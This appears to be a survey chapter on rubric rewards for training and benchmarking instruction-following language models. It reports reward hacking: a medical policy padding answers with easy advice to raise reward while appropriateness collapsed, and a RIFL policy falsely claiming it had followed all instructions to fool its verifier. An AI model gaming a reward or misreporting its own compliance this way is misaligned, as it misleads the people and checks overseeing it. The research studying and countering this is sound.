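Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues counted how often the combined scores put a whole group of responses in the right order. On one dataset, raw scores did so for 75.3% of groups and rescaled scores for 70.3%, even though the team used the true labels to do the rescaling. Rescaling hurt partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion. Simple yes-or-no verdicts ordered only 31.4% of groups correctly, largely because they produce so many ties.

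Their method limits extreme scores. For each group of responses, it estimates a typical low and a typical high score, then clips anything outside that range, so a very confident verdict can no longer outweigh several moderate ones. Among the methods they compared, this one ranked responses best and gave the best WritingBench score when used as a GRPO reward. Yes-or-no verdicts don't remove the imbalance either, because their gain also varied between criteria. A verifier separates met from unmet more reliably on some criteria than on others. Even with perfect verdicts, equal weights can be a problem if the criteria differ in importance.

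### How easy criteria can pay for a critical one

In the film-crew prompt from ComplexConstraints, the memo must not name the sick crew members. The rubric has 33 criteria, so a response that names them but does everything else correctly still gets a fractional reward of 0.97. A response that omits the names but misses two formatting requirements gets less.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how this kind of trade affects medical advice. A weighted sum rewards a given increase in the chance of meeting a criterion in proportion to that criterion's weight, regardless of its difficulty. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning to decide correctly whether a patient needs emergency care, but it needs almost none to add a reminder to drink water. A policy can therefore collect more reward by adding easy advice than by improving its decisions.

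This incentive is visible before training. The team edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and measured two scores. Rubric coverage is the model's HealthBench score under detailed criteria for each case, which are similar in kind to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on a smaller set of physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers became about four times as long.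 Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that prompt, one of which required the response not to bury the referral in text.

### Groups that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into groups and pays for a group only if the response satisfies all of it. For emergency medicine, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. If I_k is the set of criteria in group k, the reward is:

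$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here q_i is 1 if the response meets a desirable criterion or avoids an undesirable behaviour, and 0 otherwise. W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k. The formula gives a weighted fractional reward if every criterion has its own group, and the all-or-nothing reward if all criteria share one group.

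Grouping changes how much each improvement is worth. If p_i is the chance of satisfying criterion i, and the criteria are independent, then:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \ne i} p_j$$

Suppose a group carries a third of the total weight and has three equal criteria. The policy makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time, gives the correct warning signs 90% of the time and mentions fluids 50% of the time. Raising the chance of the right decision by 10 percentage points adds 0.015 to the expected reward. Raising the chance of mentioning fluids by the same amount adds only 0.006, because mentioning fluids adds no reward when the decision is wrong. Under a weighted sum, each improvement would add 0.011.

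Grouping alone can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Each ProRubric group therefore ends with a failure clause, a sentence naming something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk medical test didn't lower the weighted sum but reduced the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

Before training, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph that includes the failure clause. The verifier then gives one verdict per paragraph, rather than judging each criterion separately and multiplying the verdicts.

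The team also tested simpler changes. These are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
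| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, so summing the criteria caused a good part of that loss. A tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length wasn't the main cause. A holistic score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit within each group, so strict grouping may not be necessary. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

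The single-group version has the same weakness as an all-or-nothing reward. In about two-thirds of its GRPO groups, every response earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. This may explain its lower coverage.

ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. Its reward adds across groups, so a policy can raise its reward by writing more, and answers averaged 9,800 characters after training, compared with 3,000 before. Supervised training on good answers from RubricHub scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, although it lost more on a separate medical exam. For this task, imitating good answers may work better than a rubric reward.

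The size of the collapse also depends on the judge. The scores above came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians almost as well as an average physician did. A judge from the same family as the training verifier showed a smaller fall, giving 78.0 to the untrained model, 69.8 to the weighted sum and 75.9 to ProRubric. GPT-5.6 Luna gave them much lower scores of 33.7, 14.4 and 20.3, respectively. All three judges ranked the untrained model first and the weighted sum last.

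Other methods protect critical criteria more directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the privacy rule were labelled essential, the film-crew response would score zero instead of 0.97. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others, so that a response can't earn credit for a later step after failing its prerequisite. Both methods need someone to identify the essential criteria or the dependencies correctly, just as ProRubric needs sensible groups.

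### Dialogue, writing and science

The weighted sum did less harm in dialogue and writing than in medicine, and instruction following has more in common with the first two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate policies in four domains and scored each on 200 prompts with the same four general criteria. These were whether a response addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids unnecessary material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

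| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On dialogue tasks, most of the loss came from unnecessary material. Two judges who compared the answers without seeing a rubric still preferred the trained policy's answers more often than the untrained one's, so users might accept the extra length. On writing tasks, the weighted sum improved appropriateness, and both judges preferred the trained policy's answers in nearly every pair they could decide.

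The difference partly reflects what the criteria reward. Naming an item raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing. Many medical criteria only require the response to mention something, so a policy can meet them with a list. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward in every domain, including by 18.9 points in writing, so this doesn't explain why writing improved. The paper suggests that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but leaves the question open.

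A plain fractional reward seems unlikely to cause a collapse like the one in medicine when an ordinary request has several constraints of similar importance. Grouping is more useful when one failure would ruin the response, but it still improved on the weighted sum by 6.8 points in dialogue and 8.3 points in writing.

### Adding criteria to discourage bad habits

A developer can also change a reward by adding the same criterion to every rubric, a form of reward shaping. In the medical experiments, one extra criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, which explains some of the gain. The criterion was also crude. Another model reviewed a sample of the untrained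 model's answers that had failed it and judged about half of the failures unwarranted.

He and colleagues used reward shaping in RIFL because, early in their experiments, policies began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses. The claims didn't help the user, but they could cause the verifier to pass criteria that the response had failed.

For example, in a run that used the original Llama 4 Maverick as verifier, the policy answered the dragon-party prompt with an invitation and then falsely claimed to have used exactly five exclamation points. It then wrote three more versions, each labeled as rewritten or final in its heading, and had started a fourth when the printed text broke off. With the fine-tuned verifier, the policy wrote a single invitation and stopped.

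To discourage this behaviour, the team added two criteria to every training rubric:

- The response must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation".
- The response must be complete, so that its last sentence isn't cut off.

The completeness criterion penalizes a policy that keeps revising until it runs out of space. Both criteria affect the reward much more under RIFL's all-or-nothing scheme than under a fractional one. If a response meets eight ordinary criteria and is complete but adds a paragraph praising itself, its all-or-nothing reward is zero and its fractional reward is 0.9.

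He and colleagues illustrate the effect with a kindergarten teacher's request for a few jokes about numbers up to 10, about half of which should involve fruit or vegetables. Without the added criteria, the policy output a statement that its jokes met the requirements and a note after each one explaining how it fitted the request. It then revised the second joke, reprinted the whole set and started again. With the added criteria, it output only five jokes.

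The team reports that the two criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments", but the evidence is qualitative. The paper doesn't compare artefact rates or benchmark scores with and without the criteria. The fix also relies on the same verifier that the claims were meant to mislead, although spotting a paragraph of self-praise is probably easier than counting exclamation points. A response without these artefacts can still ignore the request. All five of the clean jokes involve fruit or vegetables, when the teacher had asked for about half.

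## Rubrics for long conversations and system prompts

In a conversation, the criteria for a response can come from any earlier turn or from the system prompt, not just from one message as with a single request. The system prompt holds standing instructions that a developer usually writes before the user's first message. Some instructions may no longer apply, so whoever writes the rubric has to work out which ones are in force at that turn before writing the criteria. In the song conversation, the second turn's ban on the Beatles still holds in the third. If the user had written "the Beatles are fine after all", a rubric that kept the old criterion would penalise a response for something the user had allowed.

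### Which instructions are in force

The table uses a developer's cooking assistant as an example to show seven ways an earlier message can affect the rubric for the latest request.

| Situation | Earlier messages | Latest request | What the rubric should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | "Keep every recipe under 30 minutes." | "Now a soup." | The soup takes under 30 minutes |
| Conditional instruction | "If a dish has nuts, put a warning at the top." | "A cake, please." | A warning, but only if the cake has nuts |
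| Replaced instruction | "Use cups." Later: "Use grams from now on." | "A loaf of bread." | Amounts are in grams |
| Withdrawn instruction | "Add a wine to each dish." Later: "Stop suggesting wine." | "A risotto." | No wine suggestion |
| Exception for one turn | The 30-minute rule, then "this stew can take two hours" | "Now a salad." | The salad takes under 30 minutes |
| Detail to recall | "My daughter can't eat sesame." | "A dressing for our family lunch." | No sesame |
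| Conflict with the system prompt | The system prompt allows only vegetarian recipes | "Roast chicken for six." | No recipe with meat |

A rubric author could easily misread the exception as a withdrawal of the time limit and let every later recipe take two hours. The sesame allergy is easy to miss because the user never phrased it as an instruction.

AdvancedIF has eight types of carried-context prompts. Instruction retention covers standing instructions that nothing later contradicts, and inference memory covers details such as an allergy. Layered instruction handling covers instructions that build up or evolve. In reliable version editing, the user revises a text over several turns and may refer back to an older draft, so the rubric's author has to determine which draft the user means. Self-coherence tests whether a model stays consistent with its earlier answers instead of giving way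 to the user. In irrelevant context, the user changes the subject completely, and the response shouldn't draw on the old one. The last two types are role-play and instructions to leave something out.

AdvancedIF's system-prompt categories are safety, length and formatting, tone, and language. It has no category specifically for withdrawn instructions or temporary exceptions, although layered instruction handling could include some of these cases.

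### Tracking each instruction

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, trains models on exactly these changes. The method, StateIF, keeps a record of every instruction, with its wording, who gave it, when, how long it lasts and any condition attached. Each record has one of six statuses:

- **Active:** it applies now.
- **Superseded:** a newer instruction has replaced it, either for good or for a set number of turns.
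- **Revoked:** the user has withdrawn it.
- **Expired:** its period has ended.
- **Dormant:** its condition isn't met at the moment.
- **Conflict:** it lost to an instruction from a higher authority.

When the user allows a two-hour stew, that exception supersedes the 30-minute rule for one turn. The rule is active again on the next turn.

Three language-model agents simulate 30-turn conversations to produce training data. The first plays the user and changes the instructions according to a plan. The second updates the records after each message, and a reviewer can send a faulty update back. The third writes the responses. Every turn becomes a separate training example with its own list of statuses. Filtering kept about 12,900 of the 17,800 examples. The policy first learns by imitation to begin its reasoning with the current status of the instructions, then trains with GRPO.

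The main part of the reward adds credit for obeying active instructions and subtracts some for obeying lapsed ones:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{j \in I} w_j\,\mathbb{1}[v_j \ge 0.75]}{\sum_{j \in I} w_j}$$

A is the set of active instructions, and I is the set of superseded, revoked or expired ones. The verifier's score v is 0 or 1 when the verifier is a program, and one of five levels between 0 and 1 when it is a language model. The weights w are larger for instructions that the latest message changed, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

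The set I excludes instructions whose influence nobody could detect. If a user withdraws "don't write in the first person", a response may still omit the word "I" simply because it wasn't needed. Pure prohibitions like this made up 37.8% of the lapsed instructions. Yang also waives the penalty when a response satisfies both the old and the new version of an instruction, as a 400-word answer does when the limit rises from 500 words to 800. Yang uses the 0.75 threshold because language models make most of their grading errors on partial compliance. Without it, those errors alone would have led Yang to reject 77.8% of turns with 18 lapsed instructions when selecting example responses.

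### A stale response with full credit

Consider three turns with the cooking assistant:

1. "Suggest a dinner. Keep every recipe under 30 minutes, and add a wine to each dish."
2. "Give amounts in grams from now on."
3. "Now a dessert. And stop suggesting wine."

At the third turn, three instructions are active: the response must be a dessert recipe, take under 30 minutes and use grams. Suppose the policy writes a recipe for a 20-minute chocolate pudding with amounts in grams and recommends a glass of port. The response meets all three criteria, so without the penalty it earns 1, the same as a response that leaves out the port. If a GRPO group contains two responses of each kind, all four advantages are zero, and the group provides no training signal against suggesting wine.

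With λ at 0.2, the value Yang used for the similar penalty when selecting examples, each stale response scores 1 − 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.8. The advantages become +1 for the two clean responses and −1 for the two stale ones. Any positive λ would give the same advantages here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size of λ matters when responses also differ on the active criteria. A clean response that gives amounts in cups scores 0.67, which is lower than a stale one at λ = 0.2 but higher at λ = 0.5.

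A rubric author could get much the same effect by adding a fourth criterion, "Does the response avoid suggesting wine?" An all-or-nothing reward would then give the stale response zero. Either way, the author has to check whether the user ruled out wine or only made it optional. Yang's rule that a revoked instruction should leave no trace in the response suits "stop suggesting wine". But after "you don't have to suggest wine", a penalty would punish something the user still allows.

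### Process rewards and results

Three process rewards apply to the policy's reasoning instead of its answer. The first, the state reward, compares the instructions and statuses the policy lists with the simulation's record. It uses F1, so the policy can't gain by listing every instruction it can find. The second penalises repetitive reasoning, and the third penalises inventions, such as an instruction the user never gave or a withdrawal that never happened. Yang keeps their combined range below that of the main reward, so that high scores for reasoning can't outweigh a bad answer.

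Yang trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on five public benchmarks. Their average scores across nine measures rose by 6.4, 10.3 and 12.7 points respectively. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 points on multi-turn measures and 8.6 on single-turn ones, which is consistent with the method helping with changing instructions. For the smallest model, the two gains were nearly equal, at 6.5 and 6.1.

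A comparison with *ImpRIF* (2026) also gives the method some support. ImpRIF's multi-turn reward is the share of constraints and criteria met, with no term for withdrawn instructions. On the strictest SysBench measure, Yang's 32-billion-parameter model scored 75.3 and ImpRIF's scored 69.2. On MultiChallenge, which has no withdrawn instructions, ImpRIF's model scored higher, 57.8 to 50.9. The two methods also differ in their training data and in how they reward reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole SysBench lead to the penalty.

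The paper has no ablations that remove one component at a time, so the gains could come from the penalty, from writing out the statuses, or just from practice on thousands of conversations in which instructions change. Yang also doesn't report how often the models obeyed withdrawn instructions before and after training, which would be the most direct test of the penalty.

### Beam's training environments

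The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a larger developer, Reflection, handles the same problem. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and its instruction-following training has single-turn and multi-turn parts.

In one single-turn environment, Reflection took real requests from WildChat and added constraints that a Python function can check. It put the constraint in the developer's message for 70% of tasks and in the user's message for the rest, to train the policy on instructions at both levels. A response earned reward only if it passed the function and a language model judged that it addressed the request. Reflection added the second check because training on the functions alone led the model to avoid the task. A second environment used prompts from outside vendors with about 22 criteria each, all judged by a language model.

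The reward for these long rubrics is all-or-nothing. Reflection reports that this reward led to more responses that were fully correct than a fractional reward or a mixture of the two, but gives no figures. Beam is far larger than the policy that Mehta and colleagues trained with partial credit, so it probably writes fully correct responses often enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work.

The multi-turn environment covers four situations that match or resemble those in the cooking table: keeping a standing instruction, applying a conditional instruction only when its condition is met, combining a conversation-wide rule with a requirement for one turn, and replacing an earlier instruction. Templates specify when a simulated user introduces, activates or revises each instruction. Each stored conversation includes a list of the constraints active at its last turn. The policy reads the conversation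 and writes only the final response, which again receives an all-or-nothing reward, given only if it satisfies every active constraint.

This reward has no penalty for following stale instructions. It rarely needs one when a user replaces an instruction, because a response that still uses cups, for example, fails the new criterion about grams. But when a user withdraws an instruction without replacing it, the reward doesn't penalise a response that still follows it. Beam's four behaviours don't include that case.

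Reflection reports a 24.7% gain on IFBench during reinforcement learning, without saying whether this means percentage points, and credits the gain to the single-turn environments. The finished model scores 79.6 on IFBench, the only instruction-following test in the report's table of general capabilities. The result therefore provides little evidence of whether the multi-turn training worked.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

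Statuses determine which of a user's own instructions is current. When instructions from different parties conflict, developers rely on an order of authority, often called the instruction hierarchy. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. According to *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI has since added a developer message between the system and the user. *IHDec* (2026) puts a user's earlier messages on the same general level as the latest one, and the model's own past replies below both. Authority alone therefore can't decide between a user's request for cups in the first turn and the same user's request for grams in the fourth.

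IHEval tests whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, using 3,538 examples across nine tasks, all scored by programs. In one example, the system message tells the model to list the verbs in whatever the user writes, and the user asks for a Spanish translation. Each task has three versions: one where the instructions conflict, one where they agree, and a reference version that puts them all in a single user message. Comparing results with the reference version helps show whether a model can't do the task or is following the wrong instruction. GPT-4o scored 91.9 on the reference version and 70.0 under conflict, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0.

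*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) expresses this comparison as a ratio, dividing the score under conflict by the score without conflict. Using IHEval's figures, the ratio is 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Llama.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model keeps following its system message throughout a conversation. It has 500 system messages, each with five user turns, and human annotators wrote a checklist for every turn. About a fifth of the turns conflict with the system message. GPT-4o satisfied the whole checklist on 77.8% of the compatible turns and 71.4% of the conflicting ones.

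Newer models still have this problem. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time on average. They did worst when the system prompt restricted which tools they could call. Each test has only one user turn, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether models still follow a rule by the tenth turn.

Some models don't seem to give system prompts priority over user instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), eight models fell into three groups. One group favoured the system prompt, another favoured the user, and in the third the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13%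 to 53%, though the test covered only four conflicts.

### Writing the winner into the rubric

Suppose the cooking assistant's system prompt allows only vegetarian recipes, and the user asks for roast chicken for six with a shopping list. A carelessly written rubric might require both a vegetarian recipe and a roast chicken. No response can meet both requirements, so an all-or-nothing reward would always be zero. A fractional reward would be worse, because it would give the same credit for following the system prompt as for following the user's request.

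The author has to decide the conflict in advance and drop the criterion that lost. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to follow the system prompt, reject the conflicting part of the request and still help with the rest. For the chicken request, that suggests four criteria:

- Does the response avoid giving any recipe with meat, even as an alternative?
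- Does it tell the user that it can offer only vegetarian recipes?
- Does it offer a vegetarian main course for six?
- Does it include a shopping list for that dish?

The last two stop a bare refusal from passing. The second would be wrong if the system prompt told the model to keep its instructions secret, so the rubric writer has to read the whole system prompt, not just the disputed rule. The training set also needs requests without conflicts. Otherwise a policy might learn to refuse whenever a system prompt is present.

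Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, put the order of authority into the training objective instead. A language model scores each response twice, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness to the user, ignoring the other party each time. Training then solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{user}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{sys}}] \ge \tau$$

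Each response's advantage is its user advantage plus λ times its system advantage, and the full objective also has a KL penalty. The weight λ grows whenever average compliance is below the threshold τ and shrinks towards zero once compliance is above it. This avoids guessing a fixed weight for the system prompt. Half of the 2,000 prompts contain a conflict. Chen and colleagues report gains in both scores on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

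The constraint's weakness is that it applies to an average. With τ at 0.9, a policy could obey the system prompt perfectly in nine responses and ignore it in the tenth. That may be tolerable for a rule about tone, but a rule about secret keys needs a criterion that every response must meet.

### Grading only the last turn

AdvancedIF and RIFL apply their rubrics only to the last response, as do Beam's multi-turn environment and *Rufus-Air* (2026), another recent training recipe. He and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss failures earlier in the conversation, such as gradual drift or a wrong edit. Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant to double a recipe, and it doubles everything except the flour. Two turns later, the user asks for the recipe as a numbered list. A response that formats the list correctly can meet every criterion in the final rubric even though the amount of flour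 is still wrong.

The choice of measure can greatly change a model's score. SysBench reports a session stability rate, which counts how many turns a model gets fully right before its first failure. A model that fails only the third of five turns scores 100% if only the last turn is graded, 80% by share of correct turns, and 40% on session stability. GPT-4o satisfied the checklist on 76.4% of all SysBench turns, but its session stability was 54.4%.

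Early mistakes also seem to cause later ones. When Qin and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with correct ones, scores on later turns improved. The effect was clearer in conversations whose turns build on each other, and about as small as random variation in the others. A benchmark that supplies the earlier replies can't measure this. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns, but a strong model had written the earlier replies, so the tested models' own errors couldn't affect later turns.

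Grading every turn in AdvancedIF with its own rubric would require about 11,700 rubrics instead of 1,645, because the carried-context conversations average 7.7 turns and the system-prompt conversations average 11.2. Early turns would probably need fewer criteria, since fewer instructions have been given by then.

Training would also take more compute. VerIF makes 512 verifier calls per training step, and checking every turn of conversations that average 7.7 turns would raise that to about 3,900. The policy would have to write every reply itself. Stored user messages may not make sense after these new replies, so a simulated user would have to respond instead, and someone would have to update the list of active instructions during the conversation.

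Yang's method avoids much of this expense. Each turn is a separate example with a stored history, so the policy can earn reward at any point in a conversation without a live simulated user. But the history contains selected good replies, so training doesn't teach the policy to recover from its own mistakes.

*SkillRubric* (2026), a method for agents that work with images and tools, does grade the turns that the policy writes. To reduce the number of checks, it selects the criteria relevant to each turn. It then credits the final rubric result to the turns responsible, and adds a reward to turns that make progress and a penalty to turns that lose it. In the cooking conversation, a reward like this could penalise the missing flour at the turn where the policy made the mistake. It would have to account for changing instructions, because a turn that drops the wine after the user withdraws it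 should count as progress.

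## Scoring models on rubric benchmarks

A model's score on a rubric benchmark depends partly on the judge, the rule for passing a prompt, the model's settings and the choice of prompts. Changing any of these can move the score by several points, so anyone who runs the benchmark has to fix them in advance and report them with the result.

### Two pass rates and an interval

Suppose every prompt has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its criterion pass rate is 95%, but its task pass rate is much lower:

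$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the criterion pass rate rises slightly, to 98.5%, the task pass rate doubles to 74%. The task pass rate is the better guide when one mistake makes a response unusable, such as naming a sick crew member in a memo. The criterion pass rate suits drafts that the user will correct anyway.

Reporting both the share of criteria met and the share of tasks with every criterion met shows how failures are spread across tasks. On the rubric tasks in ComplexIF, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, 14 models met 90.6% of the criteria on average. If failures were independent, the models would have met every criterion on a little over half of those tasks. They did so on 64.5%, so the failures must cluster on some of the tasks.

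A score also needs an interval. For a task pass rate p on n prompts, an approximate 95% interval is:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 points for AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts and ±9 points for ComplexConstraints' 75. Running each prompt several times averages out the randomness in a model's responses, but the score still depends on which prompts the benchmark includes. When two models answer the same prompts, counting the prompts that only one of them passes gives a more precise comparison.

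### How ComplexIF builds its tasks

ComplexIF comes from an automatic pipeline, which makes new tasks cheap. For the half of the benchmark that programs check, the pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model takes a request from an existing dataset and strips out every requirement about form, leaving only the task.
2. The pipeline draws one to three constraints from IFBench's test set, such as using certain keywords a set number of times.
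3. A simulated user plans a conversation of four to ten turns. It asks only about content, so its messages can't contradict the constraints.
4. A model works the constraints into the user's messages, the first in the opening turn and any others later. A program discards the task if a number or quoted phrase changed along the way.
5. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant and then makes up to eight attempts at the final response. The task stays only if at least one attempt meets every constraint.

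This produced the 1,245 tasks of the verifiable split. The rubric split has 1,471 tasks and covers vaguer instructions, such as keeping a persona. It uses 517 prompts from AdvancedIF. Claude Opus 4.6 moved each prompt to a new topic and wrote the user's messages and a new rubric. It then had to pass its own rubric within eight attempts. The rubrics have a median of six criteria. Programs check about a fifth of the criteria, and language models judge the rest.

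The solvability filter removes contradictory tasks, which are a real risk when a program combines constraints at random, but it leaves plenty of hard tasks. A model that succeeds on a task only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

### What made the tasks hard

The best model on the verifiable split, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. On the rubric split, task pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Most models rank similarly on the two splits, but a model can follow one kind of instruction well and the other poorly. In one rubric task, the system prompt tells the model to act as a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and to admit this when asked about later trends. The user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone and included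 the hashtags, but it offered "the absolute latest playbook" without mentioning the limit on its knowledge.

Adding constraints lowered the task pass rate sharply. On the verifiable split, models passed an average of 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two, and 12.5% of those with three. The share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40%, so each constraint was about as hard as before, but models had to meet all of them to pass. On the rubric split, the task pass rate fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20.

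Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the verifiable split from 22.3% to 37.6%, but used roughly eight times as many tokens. This complicates the main ranking, because Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning and nearly all the open ones without it. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B would have ranked second, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 36.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.5%.

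The other settings need care too. When Xu and colleagues first ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning turned on, they had it always pick the most likely next token, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit on 73% of the tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2%.

### Four to ten turns, and fifty

Each extra turn in a ComplexIF conversation raised the pass rate by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Models met constraints from the first turn as often as they met more recent ones.

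Because a strong model wrote the earlier replies, remembering instructions may be easier in the test than in real use. In one example from Xu and colleagues, every earlier reply follows the rules in force at that point, so the tested model can copy the pattern even if it has lost track of the instruction.

*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, found the opposite over 50 turns. It takes constraints from real conversations and gives them to simulated users with different personas. Accuracy fell as the conversations got longer, even with a single constraint, so the accumulation of constraints can't be the whole explanation. The drop was much larger when users introduced several constraints one after another.

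The two results are compatible. SEQUOR's conversations are at least five times as long, and it scores every turn, so a model's early mistakes probably stay in the conversation and affect later turns. Forgetting may also not start until after ten turns. EvolIF, another 2026 benchmark, could help find when forgetting starts. According to Xu and colleagues, it keeps adding and changing topics and constraints, scores every turn, and ends the conversation once the model has failed several turns in a row.

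### How much the judge changes a score

Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses to the rubric split. The table gives the task pass rates for four of the 14 models.

| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
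| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges (1 means the same order). The judges were much less consistent on single criteria. Two judges gave the same verdict about 95% of the time, but around 90% of criteria pass under any judge, so much of that agreement is expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64. The disagreements probably average out over thousands of criteria.

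Even when the overall ranking is stable, models with close scores can swap places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro under the first judge and behind it under the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 scored itself and Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points higher than the other two judges did on average. For models from other developers, that gap ranged from 2 to 6.5 points. Opus may prefer the style of its own model family, though Claude responses could also happen to benefit from a more lenient reading. Opus comes first under all three judges, so its lead doesn't depend on grading itself. Xu and colleagues checked gpt-oss-120b for the same bias and found no clear sign of it.

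### AdvancedIF, a year apart

The first AdvancedIF scores, which He and colleagues published in late 2025, are task pass rates for models with reasoning turned on. The judge was o3-mini.

| Model | Complex single requests | Carried context | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
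| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |

With minimal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average dropped by 7.5 points and GPT-5's by only 2.4.

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written training data, publishes the newest scores in its *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboards. In late 2026 its top five on AdvancedIF were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.7%, Gemini 3.6 Flash at 85.3%, Qwen3.8-Max at 85.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 84.2% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 84.0%. The sampling interval on each score is nearly ±2 points, so the order after first place is uncertain. No Gemini 4 or GPT-6 model is in the top five, although those models lead many of Mercor's other tables. Either they scored lower or Mercor hasn't tested them on AdvancedIF.

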